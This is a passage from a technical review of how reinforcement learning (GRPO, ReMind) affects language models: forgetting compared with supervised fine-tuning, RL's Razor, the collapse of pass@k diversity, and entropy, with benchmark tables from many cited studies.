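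The count rises partly because a problem that the model solves about half the time can count as solved at one check and lost at the next without any change in ability. Every further check adds more such problems to the "once solved" list. A more reliable comparison used 64 answers per problem, before and after training. It covered 700 validation problems, which the table groups by the model's success rate before RL. The last two columns give the share of problems whose success rate fell, for plain GRPO and for ReMind, a method Qin and colleagues designed to reduce such losses.

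| Success before RL | Problems | Average before | Average after GRPO | Got worse (GRPO) | Got worse (ReMind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 0% | 10.1% | – | – |
| Up to 10% | 137 | 4.7% | 44.3% | 24.1% | 16.8% |
| 10–30% | 100 | 18.7% | 63.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| 30–50% | 55 | 40.3% | 69.9% | 21.8% | 14.5% |
| 50–70% | 43 | 59.1% | 83.5% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| 70–90% | 38 | 80.6% | 85.9% | 21.1% | 18.4% |
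| Over 90% | 87 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 12.6% | 13.8% |

GRPO raised overall accuracy from 26.9% to 48.6%, but the model's success rate fell on about a fifth of the problems it could sometimes solve beforehand. That figure includes even the smallest declines, so some of them are sampling noise. Performance held up well across the group of problems the model had nearly always solved, as the slack at high success rates would suggest. On 11% of the problems it had solved at most half the time, its success rate fell to zero.

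The model also slipped on training problems it had already mastered. Qin and colleagues logged 1,275 reviews of such problems, and in 269 of them (21%) the model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. This figure is hard to interpret because the run was already using ReMind, which probably lowered it, and because problems that slipped were reviewed again and so count more than once. Some mixed results would also occur by chance. Even with no drift, a model that gets a problem right 97% of the time would give at least one wrong answer in 22% of eight-answer reviews.

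A controlled test gives better evidence of drift. Starting from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), Qin and colleagues trained the model again on the same mastered problems, either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They measured how many problems the model still answered correctly 16 times out of 16. For most of the wait, the model retained fewer problems than it did with immediate review, and the gap was larger for longer delays. Retention recovered once the problems returned to training. Luck in selecting the problems affects both versions equally, but the extra practice from immediate review may explain part of the gap.

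### Reviewing mastered problems

ReMind has the model review problems it has already mastered. Each time the model masters a problem in ordinary training, there is a one-in-four chance that ReMind adds it to a queue. At every fifth step, problems from the front of the queue replace up to a tenth of the batch, so the number of answers per step stays the same. These reviews make up about 2% of all training prompts. The model writes new answers to each review problem, and if all are right, the problem leaves the queue. If some are wrong, the mix of right and wrong answers pushes the weights towards the right ones, and the problem goes to the back of the queue for another review.

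The average score on eight image-and-text benchmarks was 57.88 before RL, 60.25 after GRPO and 64.06 after GRPO with ReMind. Three further ReMind runs averaged 64.18. Qin and colleagues ran plain GRPO only once, so we don't know how typical the 60.25 is. After two passes through the data, GRPO scored 49.7% on validation problems, still below the 53.9% that ReMind reached in one.

Most of ReMind's gain came from repeating old problems in general. When Qin and colleagues filled the same 2% with problems chosen at random from all those already seen, the average reached 62.92, about 70% of ReMind's gain. Choosing at random from only the mastered problems gave 62.40. Tracking which mastered problems the model has started to fail appears to add a point or so. Setting aside more than 2% for review did no better, possibly because the old problems displaced new ones.

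The evidence from text-only models is more limited. One such model, Qwen2.5-7B-Math, averaged 52.6 on six mathematics benchmarks with ReMind and 51.4 with ExGRPO, which reuses successful answers from earlier in training. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none of the tests involved programming.

### Which problems give RL something to learn from

Because only mixed groups change the weights, a problem's difficulty for the current model determines how much the model can learn from it through RL. In August 2026, Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* compared models that had already gone through SFT before and after GRPO, controlling for difficulty. On structured generation, in which the output must follow a fixed format, it found that headroom, the distance between the current score and a perfect one, was not enough on its own for GRPO to help.

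The same pattern appears across individual mathematics problems. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, split the 30 questions of the AIME 2025 competition by how well a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model did on them before RL. The model improved drastically on questions it had solved 22.7% of the time on average. The questions it had failed in all 32 attempts had the most room for improvement, but it still failed most of them in all 32 attempts after training. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) likewise reports little or no improvement from running GRPO only on problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts.

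Training on hard problems can also make a model worse. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the three easier levels of the MATH dataset. The model then solved 29.0% of level 4 problems, compared with 24.9% after training on all five levels. The full set included all the easier problems, so adding the harder ones evidently made the model worse at level 4. Training on a random selection as small as the easy set gave a still lower score, which rules out shorter training as the explanation.

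Training only on hard problems can make a model worse at easy ones. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on difficult MATH problems and extended the run from 512 steps to 2,048. The model got better at problems it had never solved before RL but gradually got worse at easy ones. They found the same pattern in a small image classifier whose pre-training data they fully controlled. Training it on rare classes steadily increased its errors on common ones. In both cases the training data left out the easy material, so nothing in training corrected the decline.

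Models fail to improve on some problems even when they occasionally solve them. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes examples on which reward barely rose even after training on them alone with 64 answers per group. Fine-tuning a 0.5-billion-parameter model on correct solutions from a larger model did not help with these problems either, though it worked on others. The model also learned simpler subproblems without getting better at the original problems. According to research that Bottman and Oblomkov cite, the examples that RLVR fails to teach tend to have gradients unlike those of other examples. Updates on the rest of the training set would then barely improve the model's performance on them.

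### Predicting the losses

The formula explains how a model can get worse at particular problems while its average rises, but using it to predict those losses requires gradients. The approximation is usually accurate enough. Nguyen and colleagues compared four published RL-trained models with first-order approximations built from their starting models' gradients. The KL divergence between each model and its approximation was 0.04 to 0.125 nats, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models made by SFT. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound under which the error can grow with the square of the change in the weights, and the approximation began to break down after long training on hard problems. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also rescales each weight's update separately, so an exact calculation has to weight the inner products accordingly.

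The inner products are harder to obtain because each gradient has as many entries as the model has weights. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* says that calculating them directly takes an extreme amount of computation, so it measures changes in the answers instead. Bottman and Oblomkov could measure gradients because they needed only the average gradient for each of two classes of question and a single verdict. Subject labels are a poor substitute for the inner products, since the two benchmarks that moved in opposite directions in Hu and colleagues' code run both consist of Python problems.

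Using another model trained from the same base to predict which problems will improve may take less compute. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared eighteen RL runs on two base models and found that independent runs from the same base tended to improve on the same problems, but that these problems differed between the two bases. Checkpoints from existing runs predicted the improvements better than any signal available before training. A developer starting from a new base model has no such checkpoints and would have to do a training run first to get them.

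## Why reinforcement learning often forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

All the losses described so far come from comparing a model after RL with the same model before it. A developer who wants to teach a model something new also needs to know how much the usual alternative, SFT, would damage the model's other abilities. In most direct comparisons SFT damages them more than RL does, although the size of the difference depends heavily on how the researchers ran the SFT.

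### The same questions, two kinds of training

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science and programming, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. To compare models that had gained different amounts in mathematics, they defined a transferability index:

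index = 100 × average relative gain on the other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics

The relative gain on a benchmark is the change in score divided by the starting score, so a rise from 40% to 50% counts as 25%. For a model that improved in mathematics, a positive index means that it also improved on the other tasks. RL-trained models consistently had higher indices than SFT-trained models, whose indices were often negative on the non-reasoning tasks.

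Published models differ in many ways besides the training method, so Huan and colleagues also trained their own. They started every version from Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pre-trained, and used the same set of mathematics questions. They trained the RL version with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. They trained the SFT versions to imitate correct solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had produced with its long "thinking" mode either on or off. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

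| Benchmark | Before | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
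| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved every score. SFT on the thinking solutions came close to RL in mathematics, but it lowered the average on the last four benchmarks from 45.7% to 21.1%, while RL raised that average to 53.2%.

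These scores are more informative than the index. SFT with thinking off has the highest index for other reasoning, 741.5 against 79.6 for RL, because its gain in mathematics was so small. Most of the relative gain for all three versions also comes from ACPBench, where the starting score was very low. Some of the contrast probably comes from the form of the answers. HaluEval normally requires a yes-or-no answer, so a score of 2% is far below what guessing would give and suggests that the SFT models had stopped answering in the expected way.

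Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether a model could still do a task after its rules changed. They gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some SFT either RL or more SFT, using equal computation. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the test used left and right. The share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with SFT. The prompt stated the rule every time, so the SFT model had evidently learned to ignore it.

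The title overstates the result on the card game, where the RL model still failed 85% of the time. Without SFT first, every RL run on that game failed because the model's rambling answers gave the checker nothing to reward. RL also couldn't restore performance under the new rule after too much SFT.

### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains the difference by how far each method moves the model. The argument starts from the fact that a model can usually do a task perfectly in many ways. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. It could reach 100% accuracy by always giving A, always giving B or mixing the two.

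RL makes the correct answers that a model already gives more likely. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Ideally, RL removes the wrong answers and keeps A and B in their original ratio, so they end at 75% and 25%. The KL divergence from the starting model is then −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. SFT trains the model to imitate example answers, which may be far from its own. If the examples always use B, the divergence is 2.3 nats, and it is much larger if they use an answer that the model would almost never have written. Shenfeld and colleagues call RL's tendency to reach the solution nearest the starting model "RL's Razor". They prove that it holds under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet, so the proof only makes the tendency plausible for real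 models.

The second half of the argument is that this divergence predicts forgetting, even when researchers measure the divergence only on prompts from the new task. This is surprising because the measurement leaves out every other kind of prompt. If the relationship holds, a developer could estimate forgetting during training without testing every old ability.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They ran dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and older tasks. The RL runs had no KL penalty. As RL improved the new task, scores on older ones barely changed, whereas SFT's gains on the new task came with losses on the older ones, most sharply after mathematics training.

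Hundreds of such runs would take too much compute with language models, so the closest test of the theory used a tiny image classifier. It first learned two tasks, recognising clothes and labelling handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even number counted as a correct label for an even digit, and likewise for odd digits, so the second task had many perfect solutions. The researchers then trained the classifier further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. One SFT version had to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while RL rewarded any label that was correctly even or odd.

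Across all methods, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The best measure of change in the weights accounted for 58%, and the best measure of change in internal activations for 55%. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

If divergence is what matters, SFT should forget very little when its examples come from the perfect solution closest to the original model. In the toy task, this solution is easy to calculate by taking the classifier's original predictions for each image, removing the wrong labels and scaling up the rest to total 100%. SFT on labels drawn from these adjusted predictions forgot even less than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. These results are the best evidence that RL's advantage comes from the answers it trains on rather than the algorithm.

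The relationship is less reliable in language models. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that it did not always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that divergence in a model's outputs does not fully predict what it forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a larger shift on a new task should disrupt old ones.

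### Training on the model's own answers

RL differs from SFT in at least three ways that could protect old abilities. It is on-policy, meaning it trains on the current model's own answers. It also makes wrong answers less likely, and it often includes a KL penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues used the chemistry questions to separate the effect of on-policy data from that of learning from incorrect answers. Training only on correct answers sampled from the current model caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Using both correct and incorrect answers from other models led to forgetting similar to that from SFT. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Many RLVR runs leave the penalty out, and these results suggest that they often get much of the same protection from on-policy data. The ICML 2026 version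 of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* also credits on-policy training, whether the signal comes from RL or supervised learning.

The answers have to stay up to date, however. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training, the model still forgot a lot. It forgot little or nothing when they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The first result doesn't fit RL's Razor well, because the model's own correct answers are exactly the kind of examples that were ideal in the toy task. The model may have forgotten because it overfitted to a small sample of those answers. A tenfold lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, reduced the forgetting but also the gain on the new task.

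Training on examples the model didn't write can cause forgetting in more than one way. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes most forgetting to tokens where the model is confident and the example contradicts it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that even correct examples can cause forgetting if they also teach a particular style. Mixing in some of the model's own answers can help. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and measured the average change in scores on the earlier ones. In the worst case, scores fell by 13.9 points with plain SFT. Adding the model's own answers to earlier tasks, at 10% of the data, reduced the drop to 0.7 points, and adding them at 1% reduced it to 2.3.

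### Changes inside the model

Huan and colleagues measured how far training moved a model's average internal activations, and the overall amount of movement cannot explain why their RL model forgot less than their SFT model. On mathematics, the RL model moved less than the SFT model with thinking on (8.5 against 19.2). But on the non-reasoning tasks the two moved almost equally far (36.9 for RL and 38.2 for SFT), although the RL model improved on those tasks and the SFT model lost more than half its score.

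Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for more specific changes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and with RL on the same data. They then used a separate network to break each model's activations into features, or recurring patterns of activity. All the models shared one list of features so that they could be compared directly. Most features appeared in both the starting and trained models. SFT quickly added many specialised features that then stayed fixed, whereas RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

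To find features that might help on untrained tasks, Shi and colleagues collected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the starting model did not. They kept the features that were more active in the RL model than in the starting model on these questions in every task. Switching these features off made the RL model significantly worse, and strengthening them in the starting model improved it, even on tasks that were not used to select the features.

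This shows that the features matter, but not what they do. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% before training, no better than guessing, and 50.5% after RL. It may mainly have learned to give a usable answer, and a feature for doing so would help on every task. Qwen2.5-7B started at 77.6% and scored 76.1% after RL, but 30.1% after SFT. The evidence that RL preserves existing skills is therefore stronger than the evidence that it adds new general ones.

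### Gentler fine-tuning

Much of the forgetting attributed to SFT may come from settings chosen only to maximise performance on the new task. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated some of Chen and colleagues' experiments with the published SFT settings and with gentler ones. The gentler runs used a tenth to a fifth of the published learning rate and updated the weights after every 16 or 32 examples instead of every 128. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on five others, in percentage points.

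| Model and new task | SFT, published settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

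Gentler SFT preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO in the larger model, but GRPO still caused less forgetting in the smaller one. The comparison somewhat favours SFT, because Joshi and colleagues chose its settings for good retention but tried only one set of GRPO settings per experiment. Still, a lower learning rate eliminated a 33-point loss, so that loss cannot be an unavoidable result of learning from someone else's answers.

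Poor settings may not explain the whole difference, since Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a range of learning rates and batch sizes and still found a clear advantage for RL. The two groups' results conflict most directly on the chemistry questions. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT could reach high accuracy only with substantial forgetting, in Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Joshi and colleagues used SFT to raise the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 34.6 points, and the model lost only 1.4 points elsewhere. The conflict is unresolved, but different example answers or different tests of old abilities could explain it.

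Joshi and colleagues also found the largest losses on tasks where the model had to write out an answer, such as programming. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tasks fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests. As with HaluEval, the model may retain more knowledge than its written answers show.

### Less forgetting, but still some

A model trained with RL can forget less than one trained with SFT and still end up worse than it was before training. For example, *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained agents to predict what would happen after each action, such as which objects they would find on a table. The SFT version learned to reproduce the actual result word for word. The RL version reasoned first and earned a reward if its prediction was close in meaning to the actual result. The paper trained Qwen2.5-7B on household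 chores in ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks. The table shows the change in scores on unrelated tests, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | Qwen2.5-7B, RL | Qwen3-8B, SFT | Qwen3-8B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | −10.1 | −2.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | −3.0 | −2.0 | −2.4 | −1.1 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
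| GSM8K (mathematics) | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | −7.6 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −3.9 | −2.8 | −2.2 | 0.0 |

With both models, RL's average loss on other tasks was a little under 40% of SFT's, but none of its scores there improved. The smaller differences could easily be noise. RL was also being compared with SFT that had gone badly on the training task itself. SFT cut Qwen2.5-7B's success at the household chores from 13.0% to 2.8%, while RL raised it to 32.6%.

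The study also found that RL changed fewer weights and suggests that this may help explain the better retention. But in Shenfeld and colleagues' runs, RL's updates looked sparse only because the number format rounded very small changes away. With a more precise format, the sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same.

The out-of-domain losses that Hu and colleagues measured are therefore compatible with RL's advantage over SFT. They compared the trained model with the model before RL, which had already learned to reason and answer questions from R1's solutions. Huan and colleagues started from a model that had only been pre-trained. It had much more to gain from learning to answer properly, and such gains can hide losses. Longer training also gives a model more time to drift, as in Hu and colleagues' extended mathematics run. On-policy training does little to prevent forgetting when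 the new behaviour conflicts directly with an old one, as it did for Bottman and Oblomkov's bug-finding model.

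## Better single answers, fewer different solutions

RL can also narrow the range of problems a model solves in the domain it trains on, even as its average score there rises. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 answers per problem, however, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 99.4% chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 is about 99.7%. The RL-trained model never solves B, so its average pass@256 is 50%. The RL-trained model has the higher average only up to six answers per problem.

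### Where the base model overtakes

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this crossover in mathematics, programming and problems with images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained with RL-trained versions of the same models. For programming and problems with images, the starting models had already been fine-tuned. They drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem, depending on the benchmark. The RL-trained models led when k was small, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

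Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run, in which Qwen2.5-7B trained on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the model's percentage scores on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, other problems | pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
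| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the other problems, the first 150 training steps brought over four-fifths of the gain in pass@1 but less than a sixth of the loss in pass@256. Yue and colleagues compared models trained with six RL algorithms, and three had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on these problems, so RL does not always cause the crossover.

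Training on different data gave a similar result. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set. Average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth pass and the twentieth, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

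Yue and colleagues went further, concluding that the base model can already produce every solution the RL-trained model finds. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

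They also measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 1 means a model was certain of every token, and 2 means it was as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing a coin toss. For two AIME problems, they calculated the base model's perplexity on 16 answers from each model. Perplexity was about as low for the RL-trained model's answers as for the base model's most typical answers, so the base model could plausibly have written them. But two problems are not much evidence, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one token that the base model would choose once in a million times raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

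Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's answers, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers beat its base model at every value of k. To find out why, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (May 2025), distilled a model of their own using a teacher's answers only to questions that the base model could already sometimes solve. Its accuracy improved but the range of problems it could solve did not, whereas DeepSeek's distilled model improved on both. They concluded that distillation widens this range by adding knowledge, and that a better style of reasoning is not enough. DeepSeek's model also learned from some 800,000 answers, so the quantity of training may explain part of the difference.

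### Why rare solutions disappear

RL reinforces only the answers it samples. In groups of eight, problem A produces both right and wrong answers 94% of the time, and problem B only 15% of the time. Averaged over many groups, A has about eleven times as much effect on the weights as B. If the two problems' gradients conflict, training on A lowers B's success rate, and training on B does little to raise it again. Once the model stops producing right answers to B, RL has none to reinforce and can't reverse the decline.

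Kim and colleagues compared progress on easy and hard questions by sampling 256 answers to each question before and after RL. On training questions that their 1.5-billion-parameter model had originally got right 65 to 128 times, its success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points. On those it had got right one to four times, the rate rose by 0.6 points. Among test questions that it had also got right one to four times, 17% had no right answers after training. Kim and colleagues see this as RL sacrificing difficult questions, but chance could produce a similar figure. A model with a true success rate of 2 in 256 fails 256 times in a row 13% of the time, and 22% of the questions in this group moved up to a group with a higher success rate. Their data are therefore better evidence that RL lacks benefit on hard questions than that it does harm.

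The mathematics runs of Nguyen and colleagues give stronger evidence of harm. Correct solutions from before RL became less likely, and pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the probability of correct solutions went with larger drops in pass@128.

A model can also lose variety within a single problem. If it gives one correct solution 30% of the time and another 10%, training would ideally preserve that ratio, as in *RL's Razor*. But the model samples the more common solution three times as often, and so reinforces it three times as often. If every answer had its own separate score, the expected update to each correct answer's score would be proportional to its current probability, and the gap would keep widening. This doesn't hurt performance on that problem, but the abandoned method may be the only one that works on another.

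In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a constructed example to prove that even the best answer can nearly vanish while reward rises. Their base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Basic RL first makes that answer exponentially rare, then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit large improvements is too weak to stop the collapse. The example has only one prompt, so it must involve partial credit. If the reward were always 1 or 0, the average reward on that prompt would equal the chance of a right answer, so one could not rise while the other fell. Huang and colleagues prove that periodically resetting the penalty's reference to the current model solves the problem. In an experiment by Yue and colleagues, a small KL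 penalty towards a fixed reference left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

### Falling entropy

As the model concentrates on fewer answers, its entropy falls. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when two tokens are equally likely. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that it dropped sharply early in RL runs that took no steps to preserve it. They fitted the relation

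R = −a × e^H + b

where R is performance on the test tasks, H is the entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.8, performance would be 40% at an entropy of 0.69 nats and could never exceed 60%, its value at zero entropy. On this account, the model pays for accuracy with entropy and stops improving when it runs out.

Entropy falls when the tokens that a model already favours also tend to have high advantages. Cui and colleagues found this pattern through most of training, so they restrained updates on the tokens where it was strongest, and performance improved. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse. It also finds that more severe collapse is associated with poorer calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy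 less well.

The fitted curve does not show that low entropy itself limits performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites conflicting results, including a study in which minimising entropy improved performance. Yue and colleagues tested the link to pass@k by raising the RL-trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until its entropy matched the base model's. The RL-trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

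### Can RL go beyond its base model?

A language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it could solve almost any problem. In practice, "unsolvable" means that the model failed within a set number of attempts. Kim and colleagues calculate that if a model fails all 256 attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1.2%. The useful question is therefore whether RL can train a model to often find solutions that the base model almost never finds.

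Large values of k can exaggerate the base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes a stricter measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems for which at least a proportion τ of the model's answers are right. In the example with problems A and B, the base model covers both at a threshold of 1%, both models cover only A at 10%, and only the RL-trained model still covers A at 50%.

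Another approach is to check the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer only if a judge model also accepted the steps leading to it. An RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B still scored highly under this rule, although its advantage over the base model was less clear on two of the five benchmarks. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that the rule makes much less difference with newer models, with the average gap between the ordinary and stricter scores falling from 19.7 points to 4.1.

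Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard GSM8K problems and found that, for 24 of them, at least one answer was reached by sound reasoning. They also found the crossover in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

Average pass@256 can fall even when the model gains new abilities. In their 20-pass run, Chen and colleagues found that the model learned early in training to solve some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They also tried updating only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO learns nothing from these problems because it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves every answer with zero. Their version gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the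 average, so training still made those answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues found that RL changed the quality of the answers as well as their frequency. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers raised test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on the RL-trained model's answers raised accuracy to 74.2%, close to the 74.8% that RL itself achieved. The RL-trained model's answers evidently contained something useful that the base model's usual correct answers lacked, though the base model might still have occasionally produced similar ones.

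RL may have more to add when a model uses tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search engine. On 100 two-step questions, where the second search depended on the result of the first, the RL-trained agent solved five that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts, and lost one. It also gained five and lost one on 100 questions with two independent searches. On 100 mathematics problems outside the training data, it gained three and lost three, which suggests how many changes chance can produce. The ten gains and two losses on search questions are probably a real but small improvement. SFT on the same training questions reduced the number of solvable two-step questions from 77 to 73.

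The largest reported expansion comes from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, who combined RL with a little outside help. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample 256 answers to each training problem and sort the problems by how soon a right answer appears.
2. Choose ten problems that the model solves only after many attempts and ten that lie just out of reach, and fine-tune the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them.
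3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes the hardest ones but still has enough that the model sometimes solves.

They repeat this three times, each time measuring again what the model can solve. The teacher's solutions are meant to help the model get its first correct answers on problems it used to fail. If even one answer in a group is then right, GRPO has something to reinforce.

Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas plain RL lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, so the models must also have begun to fail 38 problems that they used to solve. These counts are approximate at best. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the count is 86.

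Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of R1 had a pass@1 of 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH-500, perhaps because it reached its token limit or formatted its answers wrongly. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* found that raising the token limit alone could change pass@64 by more than fifty points. Some problems may therefore count as newly solvable only because the answers became shorter or better formatted. The comparison lacks a model trained on the teacher's solutions without RL, so it is good evidence that a base model's limits can move, but not that RL alone moved them.

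### When the lost solutions matter

The RL-trained model in the opening example is clearly better for a user who takes the first answer. The loss matters to someone who can generate many answers and check them. With a reliable checker, 149 answers from the base model give a 95% chance of solving problem B, while the RL-trained model will never solve it, however many answers it generates.

Majority voting depends less on rare solutions because it returns the most common answer, and a right answer that appears 2% of the time will rarely win. But it works less well if RL makes the model repeat the same mistake, because extra votes then add no information.

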